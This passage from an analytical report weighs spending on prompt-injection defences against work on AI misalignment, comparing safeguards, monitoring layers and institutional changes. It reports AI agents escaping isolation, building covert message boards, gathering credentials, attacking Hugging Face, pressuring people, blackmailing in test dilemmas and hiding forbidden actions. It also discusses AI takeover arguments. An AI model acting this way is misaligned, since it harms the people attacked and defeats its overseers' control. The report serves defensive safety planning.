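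One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so an isolated result like this isn't surprising.

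The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but they don't show what years of such coverage would do. The present harms in the experiments included bias, misinformation and job losses, and people may react differently to prompt injection, which is less familiar.

The experiments also measured concern rather than spending. Participants can rate both risks highly, but money a company spends on one risk is no longer available for the other. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate shouldn't be "either-or", and the results support that view of debate. To test whether talk of catastrophe takes money from work on present harms, researchers would need to see what funders and safety teams cut when they added work on misalignment.

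The total budget isn't fixed either. Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments weaken security in the near, medium and long term when they remove safety oversight to win an AI race. If so, both sides of the dispute about priorities may lose more from a smaller total budget than from the other side getting a larger share.

### Dividing the budget

A company can avoid relying entirely on one view of the risks by guaranteeing minimum funding for each risk and reallocating the rest as evidence comes in. With $10 million, for example, it might reserve $4 million for prompt injection and tool misuse and $3 million for misalignment, then review how to allocate the other $3 million every six months. These figures are illustrative, and the company would need to justify each one.

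The minimum budget for present threats should cover what the company owes its customers by law or contract, plus any safeguards that clearly save more than they cost. The company can estimate those savings from its own incidents and tests. If the first $4 million pays for the cheap, effective measures and the next million would prevent only $500,000 of losses, the minimum should be about $4 million.

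For misalignment, the minimum should depend on what the company couldn't rebuild in time. If hiring and training a team that can investigate hidden aims would take two years, disbanding the team for a year could leave the company unprepared for much longer than a year. The minimum should pay for the smallest useful team and the computing power it needs. A company that only uses other firms' agents may need little more than someone to monitor them, while a developer of frontier models would need far more.

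The more the company expects to learn before the next review, the larger the flexible part should be. The company should also write down beforehand which findings would lead it to move the money. It might shift $1 million to injection if newly written attacks succeed more than 5% of the time, and the same amount to misalignment if an agent evades its monitor or carries an unwanted aim from one task to the next. Without such rules, most of the flexible money would probably go to injection, because injection tests produce new figures every week. A dramatic incident could also lead the company to shift money to misalignment for reasons that have little to do with long-run risk.

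This approach works better for money and staff than for some laws. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work where the two views call for opposite policies. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligent system, but it would also concentrate power and could weaken society's defences against ordinary misuse. A government can't fully pursue both policies, and a mixture might achieve neither aim. They think compromise is healthy in research funding, where paying for one project doesn't make another less effective.

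## Do the same safeguards reduce both risks?

A company has less need to split its budget between the two risks if one safeguard works against both. In the earlier example, $1 million of injection safeguards saved $2.4 million a year, and $1 million of misalignment work saved p × $2 billion, where p was the yearly probability of a $10 billion disaster. Suppose a shared safeguard also costs $1 million and is three quarters as effective against each risk as the specialised purchase. It would save $1.8 million plus p × $1.5 billion a year, which is the most of the three when p is between 0.04% and 0.36%. Two advisers who put p at 0.05% and 0.3% would disagree about which specialised purchase is better, but both would choose the shared safeguard.

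In August 2026, OpenAI grouped its safeguards for developing models into monitoring to detect bad behaviour, security measures to limit what a model can reach, and alignment to make harmful actions less likely. Monitoring and security measures deal with what an agent does, so they can work whether the trouble starts with an attacker or the model. Alignment training changes the model itself, and it is much less clear that training against one risk helps with the other.

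### Limiting what an agent can reach

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate least privilege with an organisation that puts an agent in charge of purchasing. To save effort, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who gains influence over the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions. If the agent could only draft payments, the attacker could not use it to approve them. The same limit would stop the agent from approving a payment to meet a target when no attacker was involved.

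Least privilege therefore depends very little on the model's intentions, as long as ordinary software enforces the limits. However, it does depend on someone being able to work out in advance what access the task needs. The small firm's assistant has to be able to pay suppliers, so both the £4,000 theft and the split invoice used access it needed for its job. A list of approved bank accounts would have stopped the theft but not the split payments, which went to a genuine supplier. To stop those, the firm would have to apply its £5,000 limit to each invoice instead of each payment.

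Least privilege also depends on the agent being unable to get more access elsewhere. A thief who hijacks an office assistant usually wants the access the assistant already has, whereas the agents in July looked for credentials they hadn't been given. As models get better at hacking, it becomes less safe to assume that they can't get more access.

Isolation separates an agent from other systems and often from the internet. It can protect against prompt injection because an isolated agent encounters fewer malicious inputs and has fewer ways to send stolen data out. It only limits the damage from misalignment, because the source of the problem is the agent itself. It also assumes that the model can't get through the barriers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that July's events showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable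 models.

OpenAI now designs its research network so that one compromised program doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. It has removed some shared services and reduced standing privileges, which is access that stays on even when nobody is using it. According to 日本時事新聞, training now takes place offline and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

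OpenAI reported that these changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environments, with safety and alignment work given priority. A developer can accept such delays more easily than the small firm can accept isolating its office assistant, which would be useless if it couldn't read suppliers' emails.

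### Checking what an agent does

Human approval works against both risks if the person sees what the agent is about to do. The firm's manager might notice an unfamiliar bank account in the attacker's payment, or three payments to one supplier on the same day. But if the manager reads only the assistant's own summary, approval depends on the assistant being honest and well informed. The approval screen should therefore take the amount, account and invoice number directly from the payment system.

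Approving payments also takes the manager's time. If the assistant makes 300 payments a month and each check takes two minutes, checking them all would take ten hours. If the firm requires approval only for large payments and new accounts, the manager might have 15 to check, which would take half an hour, and would probably check each one more carefully. This works only if the firm chooses the right payments to check. In a large training run, thousands of agents may act at once, so people can approve very few actions individually and developers rely on automated monitoring.

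OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring, followed by a human response. In the lowest layer, small detectors read the model's internal activity. Above it are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. OpenAI had explained in August that the detectors run on every token the model produces and pass possible problems upwards. The higher layers use more computing power to examine the monitored agent's actions and any reasoning available to them.

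These monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, any of which could come from a hijacked agent or a misaligned one. After a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they don't yet know why the agent misbehaved.

The cause is often easier to find after a prompt injection, since investigators can look for the instructions in the emails or web pages the agent read. A misaligned agent may have read nothing unusual, so its written reasoning can be the best evidence of what it was trying to do. That evidence is becoming less reliable because, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude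 models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies how models work internally, is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already uses some of these tools, but Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

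Monitoring is one of the few safeguards with a published figure for its overhead. OpenAI's figure is roughly 20% on top of the computing power being monitored, though this varies substantially between kinds of work. Constantin called it "a fifth of the machine", which is slightly too high even if OpenAI monitors everything, because the monitors would then use a sixth of the combined total. If a company used only 40% of its computing power to run monitored models, the overhead would be about 8% of its original total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson who said the figure reflects internal research, so it may not apply to a customer who runs a few agents.

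The cost of layered monitoring depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that detectors add 2% to the cost of running a model. They send 4% of its activity to a reviewer that needs twice as much computing power as the original work, which adds 8%. An investigator examines 0.5% of the activity at 20 times the original cost, which adds another 10%. If false alarms doubled the activity reaching the reviewer and the investigator, the total added cost would rise from 20% to 38%.

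A company could save money by monitoring only its most dangerous models, but it would have to know which those are. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company left its July tests unmonitored because it had underestimated the models. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, EconoTimes reports.

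### Recovering from harm and learning from it

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise favouring resilience and reversibility over efficiency, which helps with both risks. A company that keeps backups can restore a deleted drive whether an attacker ordered the deletion, the agent misread its instructions or the agent was freeing disk space for its own use. Reversibility may depend on fewer assumptions about the model than any other safeguard. It still works only if somebody notices the damage in time and the agent can't alter the backups.

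A company can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If the small firm held every payment to a new account for 24 hours, it could stop the £4,000 theft, though new suppliers would also wait an extra day for their money. But a delay can't undo a leak once someone outside the firm has read the payroll file. Reversibility can help against permanent loss of control only in the steps before it, for example by limiting an agent to changes that people can undo.

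The agencies also suggest that organisations consider other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value. If the firm pays the same rent every month, it could use a standing order, a fixed instruction to its bank. This would avoid both risks for that payment, because a standing order can't act on instructions hidden in an email or pursue a target at the firm's expense.

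Incident reporting comes too late for the first victim but can protect others. If a firm reports the fraudulent email, other users of the same assistant can block it, and if a firm reports the split invoice, the developer can test for that behaviour. Both reports are useful because copies of one model tend to behave alike, though the reports may not predict its successor's behaviour well. Reports also need to identify the cause where possible, since blocking a sender won't stop an assistant from splitting invoices.

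OpenAI has drawn on the July incidents in its work on both risks. Its guidelines for safety cases include investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* draws on the same incidents for proposals to help cyber defenders. These proposals cover alignment and monitoring as well as security and incident response.

### Does training carry over from one risk to the other?

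A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in outside material. If this works, the small firm's assistant will ignore the hidden line in the email, but it may still split an invoice, because the owner set the target it is trying to meet. An assistant with no unwanted aims could also send £4,000 to a thief if it mistook the hidden line for the owner's instruction. Training against one problem therefore doesn't remove the need to train against the other, though it might help in practice.

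The most detailed evidence on how far alignment training carries over comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The test cases were fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more of this material.

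They matched that result with 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million by training the model on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

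The advice training also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies of a test, by contrast, can improve the score without reducing misalignment elsewhere, which makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

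Training on material even less like the test also helped. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results show that alignment training can carry over to quite different situations, but they concern the model's own conduct, so they don't establish that the same training makes a model harder to hijack.

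One of the experiments comes closer to linking the two risks. Kutasov and colleagues took exercises in which a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. Training that included the altered exercises improved the model's behaviour in the dilemmas slightly faster than training on the plain ones. Practice with hostile users therefore seems to have affected what the model did when nobody was attacking it. However, the experiment compared varied exercises with plainer ones, so it doesn't measure how much the practice against jailbreaks contributed.

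Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction). After this training, the open model GPT-OSS-20B did better on alignment tests and was more robust to hostile prompts that gave it a persona to adopt. The results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. The GPT-OSS-20B result is also only indirect evidence about prompt injection, since a persona prompt is a different kind of attack.

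Fixes for a single, well-defined failure seem more dependable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods still worked in new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents worked on one failure at a time, so a lasting fix for jailbreaks is not evidence of a fix for deception.

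In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This view is more pessimistic than the May study but doesn't contradict it. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools and so didn't prepare the model to act as an agent. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it.

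A developer can therefore hope that good alignment training will help with security, but needs separate tests to find out whether it has.

### Can better alignment make misuse easier?

So far, the worry has been that training against one risk might do nothing about the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that it could make the other worse. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that is superior to people in virtually all cognitive abilities. They assume that it pursues goals, and they call it aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Their argument has four main premises:

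1. An AGI could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. A misaligned AGI might well try, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal.
3. An aligned AGI would serve the goals of the people who control it.
4. Some of those people might have malicious or thoughtless goals, and probably nobody can be trusted with so much power.

If the premises are true, developers risk a takeover by AI when alignment fails, but successful alignment also creates a risk that people will use AI to take over, since a would-be dictator needs a system that reliably follows orders.

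Critics of the second premise argue that moderate power may serve most goals as well as extreme power, and that trying to disempower humanity would have drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, for which more resources are always useful. Another objection is that an AGI might act on many learned habits instead of one consistent goal. They answer that it would probably still be able to plan, and that habits selected for usefulness could include seeking power. They call the argument credible but think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

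These replies are strongest for a system that could take over easily and weaker for the more limited systems that may come first, because a failed attempt could have serious consequences and people could still respond. The answer also depends on how alignment is defined. A model with sound values of its own might refuse a malicious owner, so it would be harder to misuse. But if its developers had got those values slightly wrong, it might also refuse their corrections.

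Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the dilemma as a tradeoff whose size depends on the alignment technique and the social context. They argue that alignment need not increase misuse in principle, but think many current techniques plausibly do. To reduce the danger from aligned systems, they recommend more robust models, control methods (safeguards that don't depend on the model being aligned) and, especially, good governance.

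Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a milder version of the tradeoff may apply to current AI. An office assistant that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to its owner, but also to anyone whose instructions it mistakes for the owner's. Training against prompt injection eases this problem by helping the assistant tell whose instructions to follow. It doesn't stop an owner from using the assistant to send fraudulent invoices, which is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look to governance as well as changes to the model.

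### Combining safeguards

Since every safeguard has gaps, a company will usually want several, preferably ones that rely on different assumptions. Suppose human approval misses 20% of harmful actions and monitoring misses 10%. If the failures are independent, only 2% of harmful actions will get past both. If both safeguards rely on the agent's account of what it is doing, they may miss the same actions, and as many as 10% could get past both. Backups and limits on access would help because they work even if the agent's account is false.

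| Safeguard | Against a hijacked agent | Against a misaligned agent | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what the attacker can use | Limits what the agent can use | Someone knows what access the task needs, and the agent can't get more | Setting and updating permissions |
| Isolation | Keeps out hostile material and keeps data in | Contains the damage | The barriers are stronger than the model's hacking ability | Delays, and less useful agents |
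| Human approval | Can stop a suspicious action | Can stop an action the owner would forbid | The person sees the real action and has time to check it | Staff time |
| Monitoring | Detects unusual actions, often with a traceable source | Detects unusual actions, though the motive may be hard to see | Harmful behaviour leaves signs that the monitor can read | Roughly 20% extra computing power for OpenAI's monitored research |
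| Reversible actions | Allows recovery, except from leaks | Allows recovery, except from permanent loss of control | Someone notices in time, and the backups are out of the agent's reach | Delays and storage |
| Incident reporting | Helps others block the attack | Helps developers and users prevent a repeat | Other agents behave similarly | Investigation time and disclosure |
| Training against injection | Makes hijacking less likely | Little direct effect | The training holds up against new attacks | Training and repeated testing |
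| Alignment training | Uncertain, with some indirect evidence of a benefit | Makes misbehaviour less likely | The training carries over to new situations | Training and testing, and possibly easier misuse |

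## What goes wrong when a framework's focus shifts?

Even a company that relies on shared safeguards has to decide which risk to watch most closely, and that choice will change over time. Between February 2025 and December 2026, the British and American governments and several leading AI developers shifted the emphasis of their safety work. Some of these shifts ended a line of work, while others changed little more than a name.

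### Did the work stop or only the label change?

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised in the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". But the announcement also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, and added a team to study criminal misuse such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start, so it may have lost little.

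Work on misalignment continued after the institute was renamed, although the new name suggested a shift from misalignment to attackers. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. AISI kept hiring for its Control and Alignment teams and set up a fund that offers academics and non-profits up to £200,000 for research on safety and security. Kyle said other government programmes would deal with bias. AI Now criticised another part of the change, the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence.

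The American change went further. In June 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center stayed within NIST, which described it as industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted its evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

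Carvao (2025) saw this as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation and speed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* instead presented it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The centre's January 2026 request for information about AI agents supports part of each reading. MeriTalk places the request within a push to move NIST from evaluating existential risk to developing security practices. Yet the centre also asked about models that "pursue misaligned objectives" when nobody has tampered with them. It therefore still treated misalignment as a threat to computer systems. Permanent loss of control, however, is hard to call "demonstrable" because it has never happened.

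By November 2026, the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST as a whole still issued guidance that autumn. But if the centre itself publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it is studying loss of control.

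When OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, it stopped testing its models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, an ability that might help someone swing an election. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and look for violations once a model was in use.

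A safety researcher whom Goldman and Kahn quote anonymously thought this reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought it a mistake, because language models were becoming more persuasive. Both could be right, since a risk can grow and still be hard to measure. But monitoring after release can catch a propaganda campaign only once it has begun. The EU's code of practice has since partly restored coverage of the risk by including harmful manipulation.

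After July 2026, attention moved back towards misalignment. OpenAI transferred staff to security, safety and alignment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of the alignment methods it was now applying more widely had been in development well before July. Misalignment research had continued, but OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the tests in which its agents broke out.

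### A judgement that outlived its facts

A framework can also fail because its focus stays the same while the models change. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable.

The judgement wasn't obviously wrong when AISI made it. Internet access is a small risk if a model can do little with it except download software, but a much larger one if the model can invent several identities and use them to pressure a stranger. Because AISI's setup had not changed, its staff had no obvious occasion to reconsider the decision. The institute reports that it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests that it lacked a reason to look again more than it lacked a better safeguard.

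On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its test agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. This could have given AISI a reason to suspend its own agents' access before they took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. Four days was enough time to do that, though not to redesign the test. But the connection would have been less obvious at the time, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of isolation, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents access.

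### Warnings that fell between teams

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face, but different people saw different warning signs. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
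| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network, which responders traced to agents in the ExploitGym test and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared software store | They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began to repair the flaws |
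| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion |

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders of the July response, eight days later, did not. Their team rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and built a new board. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board was in use, so the rebuild closed one opening but didn't change the agents' tendency to look for others.

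Professional habits may explain part of this. A security engineer who sees messages in a software store will probably look for the flaw that let someone write them. An alignment researcher might be more struck that agents meant to work alone were cooperating. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and can require several kinds of specialist.

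The delay also exposed OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, but in the accompanying blog post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have triggered" one. The June alert supports "should", because the responders had found out what the agents were doing and advised letting the test run. The May sighting is harder to judge without knowing how the internal team interpreted it and whom they told.

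### Standards that arrive late and tests that change

AI agents were already in wide use when the US centre asked, in January 2026, which security risks were unique to them and which defences worked. Responses were due on 9 March. In October, three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the US agencies published their detailed advice on agents that misbehave without an attacker.

A change in priorities can delay work on evaluations. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wanted NIST to shift from evaluating risks to developing standards and measurements, and to look at standardising evaluations later. Secrecy can also keep a finished framework from most of the people who might use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing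 frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September. Some developers may have seen it, but the public couldn't check whether it covered the kind of failure that occurred in July.

Some delay is worthwhile. The October advice covers misconfigured tests and hidden channels between agents, and guidance written in January might have omitted both. Until a standard is ready, organisations need temporary rules, such as the Five Eyes agencies' advice to assume that agents may misbehave.

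A new focus often brings new tests, which can make results impossible to compare from year to year. After OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion, its results could no longer show whether later models were more persuasive. Test conditions matter as much as the subject of the test, as the hundredfold fall under OpenAI's ordinary product settings showed. If a developer tested one model without those settings and its successor with them, the score could improve greatly even if both models were equally dangerous.

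Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10% of runs on an old test and 2% of runs on a new one, while a new model misbehaves in 4% of runs on the new test. The new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one under the same conditions, but it looks safer if its 4% is compared with the old model's 10%. The developer can find this out only if it still has the old model and is willing to pay to run it on the new test.

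OpenAI faced a version of this problem when it searched old training records for early signs of the July behaviour. It had improved its monitor using what it learned from the investigation, so the new monitor would have found more misbehaviour than the old one in the same records. Because OpenAI measured a past training run with its latest methods, the increase it found during that run probably wasn't caused by the better monitor.

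Anthropic made a similar comparison when it built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters. Until then it had relied partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It gave the system the same 8 questions and 3 generations of filter that the bounty hunters had faced, which lets it relate its new results to its old ones. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other, and took one or two days where the bounty had taken weeks or months. However, eight questions are a small sample, and the system may be weaker on questions that the bounty didn't include.

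### Attention follows the last incident

The July attack is now the best-known example of misalignment, but it also depended on ordinary carelessness. OpenAI's agents used 14 Hugging Face credentials found in a public dataset, and OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same login for the software store. An organisation that responded to the attack only by studying misalignment would leave weaknesses like these in place, and a human thief could use them just as well.

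The small firm could make the same mistake. After reading about escaped agents, its owner might pay for a program that looks for signs of scheming, while the assistant can still send money to any account named in an email.

AISI has responded to its own incident in a more balanced way, analysing it from both the security and alignment sides while still advising organisations that standard security practice is the most effective response. In one case, the agent's malicious code failed because a maintainer refused to approve it, and in another because a member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. AISI warns that the code sometimes failed only narrowly, and that stopping it depended on human vigilance. The National Cyber Security Centre found in November that attackers with AI tools were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, which is another reason to keep funding basic security.

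There is little public evidence that organisations have cut basic security in favour of work on misalignment. Anthropic's public record suggests the opposite. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase of an ambitious project, which included isolated networks, to speed up a large set of ordinary security improvements. In October, it added the physical security of its data centres to that set. Neglect of basic security after July is therefore a plausible danger, but not yet an established one.

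### When refusing to shift is the failure

AISI's open internet access shows the harm of not revisiting a decision. A research programme can become outdated in the same way, even if it was started for good reasons.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult. Meanwhile, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning was becoming less reliable.

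Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving practical problems directly and checking its progress against experiments.

The case for these shifts is strong. If Anthropic's team had kept to its original plan, it would have had less to offer the people investigating that summer's incidents, and it might still have been far from a full explanation. The team still studies misalignment, but on a different timescale, so a funder who classed all such research as "long-term" would misunderstand its current work.

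The shifts could also delay a full understanding of far more capable systems, which people may turn out to need in order to control them. Two leading teams have moved away from this kind of long-range research within about a year. Lindsey's team is keeping some basic science on how models think and generalise, which reduces the loss. But practical work will probably have an advantage when the team next reviews its priorities, because it will have results to show, while long-range research can look like a failure at every review until it succeeds.

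### Rules for revising a framework

The simplest rule is to set a date for reviewing each important judgement. If the facts change at a random moment, a yearly review leaves a judgement out of date for six months on average, and a quarterly review for about six weeks. More frequent reviews take more staff time, and reviewers may start to approve the old answer without thinking. Organisations also move their deadlines. In May, Anthropic postponed the target for the first phase of its project from 15 May to 30 September.

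AISI has adopted a stricter version of this rule. Agents used to have internet access by default during tests, but staff must now justify it. Without a justification, the agents don't get access, so an old permission can't persist just because everyone has forgotten it. However, staff in a hurry may copy the justification from the previous test.

A trigger can bring a review forward. An organisation might reconsider its safeguards whenever a model passes a set level of capability, or within two days of a serious incident at another laboratory. The second rule would have made AISI look at its own tests before 25 July, though it might still have reached the wrong conclusion. People also have to decide in advance which events will trigger a review, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble July's.

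Triggers can lower a standard as well as raise it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that this provision pointed to a race to the bottom. A developer could reduce that danger by requiring a safety argument that doesn't rest on a competitor's recklessness alone before loosening its requirements.

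An organisation can also set a minimum that no revision may remove, much as a company can guarantee some funding for each risk. The protection this gives depends on what the minimum contains, as Anthropic's experience shows. In October 2026, Anthropic retired its public alignment goal, which concerned whether its models and training followed Claude's constitution. It had already stopped routinely checking a sample of training data for this purpose, because the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed. Anthropic set no dated replacement, but promised at a minimum to keep the public constitution up to date.

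That promise lets outsiders read what Anthropic wants its models to value. It doesn't commit the company to testing whether they hold those values, although Anthropic still does such assessments. Anthropic has already changed the promise once. It had planned to publish updates within 90 days of changing the document internally. In July, it specified that the 90 days would run from the deployment of a model trained on the new version, which could be much later, and described this as a clarification. A minimum is more secure if the people who want to change it need someone else's consent, such as the board's, but a bad one may then be slow to correct.

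Publishing the reasons for a change helps readers tell a new judgement from a broken promise. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or significantly changed. Readers can see, for example, that Anthropic set a target of 1 January 2027 for its automated attack system and finished the work in October 2026. The company also aims not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

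Outsiders still have to take many of the stated reasons on trust. Anthropic admits that it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended, but it doesn't explain in its log whether it changed its mind or ran short of time. It also removes some information from the public version of its goals, partly to avoid helping attackers, though its full-time staff and board can read the whole text. An outside reviewer with access to the full version could check the reasons without making the sensitive parts public.

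A single incident process for security and alignment staff is the most direct remedy for the missed warnings. OpenAI is adding misalignment to its existing plan for safety incidents. Under the new rules, staff will have to escalate certain behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The rules will also set out which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. If such a rule had been in force on 27 June, the discovery of the message board would have gone to people with the authority to stop the test, whatever the on-call staff thought of it.

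A shared process can still be slow. On 20 September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop work that its monitor had flagged, even though it had already tightened its procedures. More escalation rules also mean more false alarms, which may lead staff to dismiss later alarms.

A shared process could also close a case too early, as the July response did, if its leaders considered the case resolved once engineers had fixed a software flaw. OpenAI could guard against this by requiring two approvals before a restart. A security engineer would confirm that the agents' route was closed, and an alignment researcher would confirm that the team had either corrected the behaviour or could contain it if the agents found another route. The second approval might take weeks, because the causes of misaligned behaviour are often hard to find, and a developer under commercial pressure would be tempted to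 waive it.
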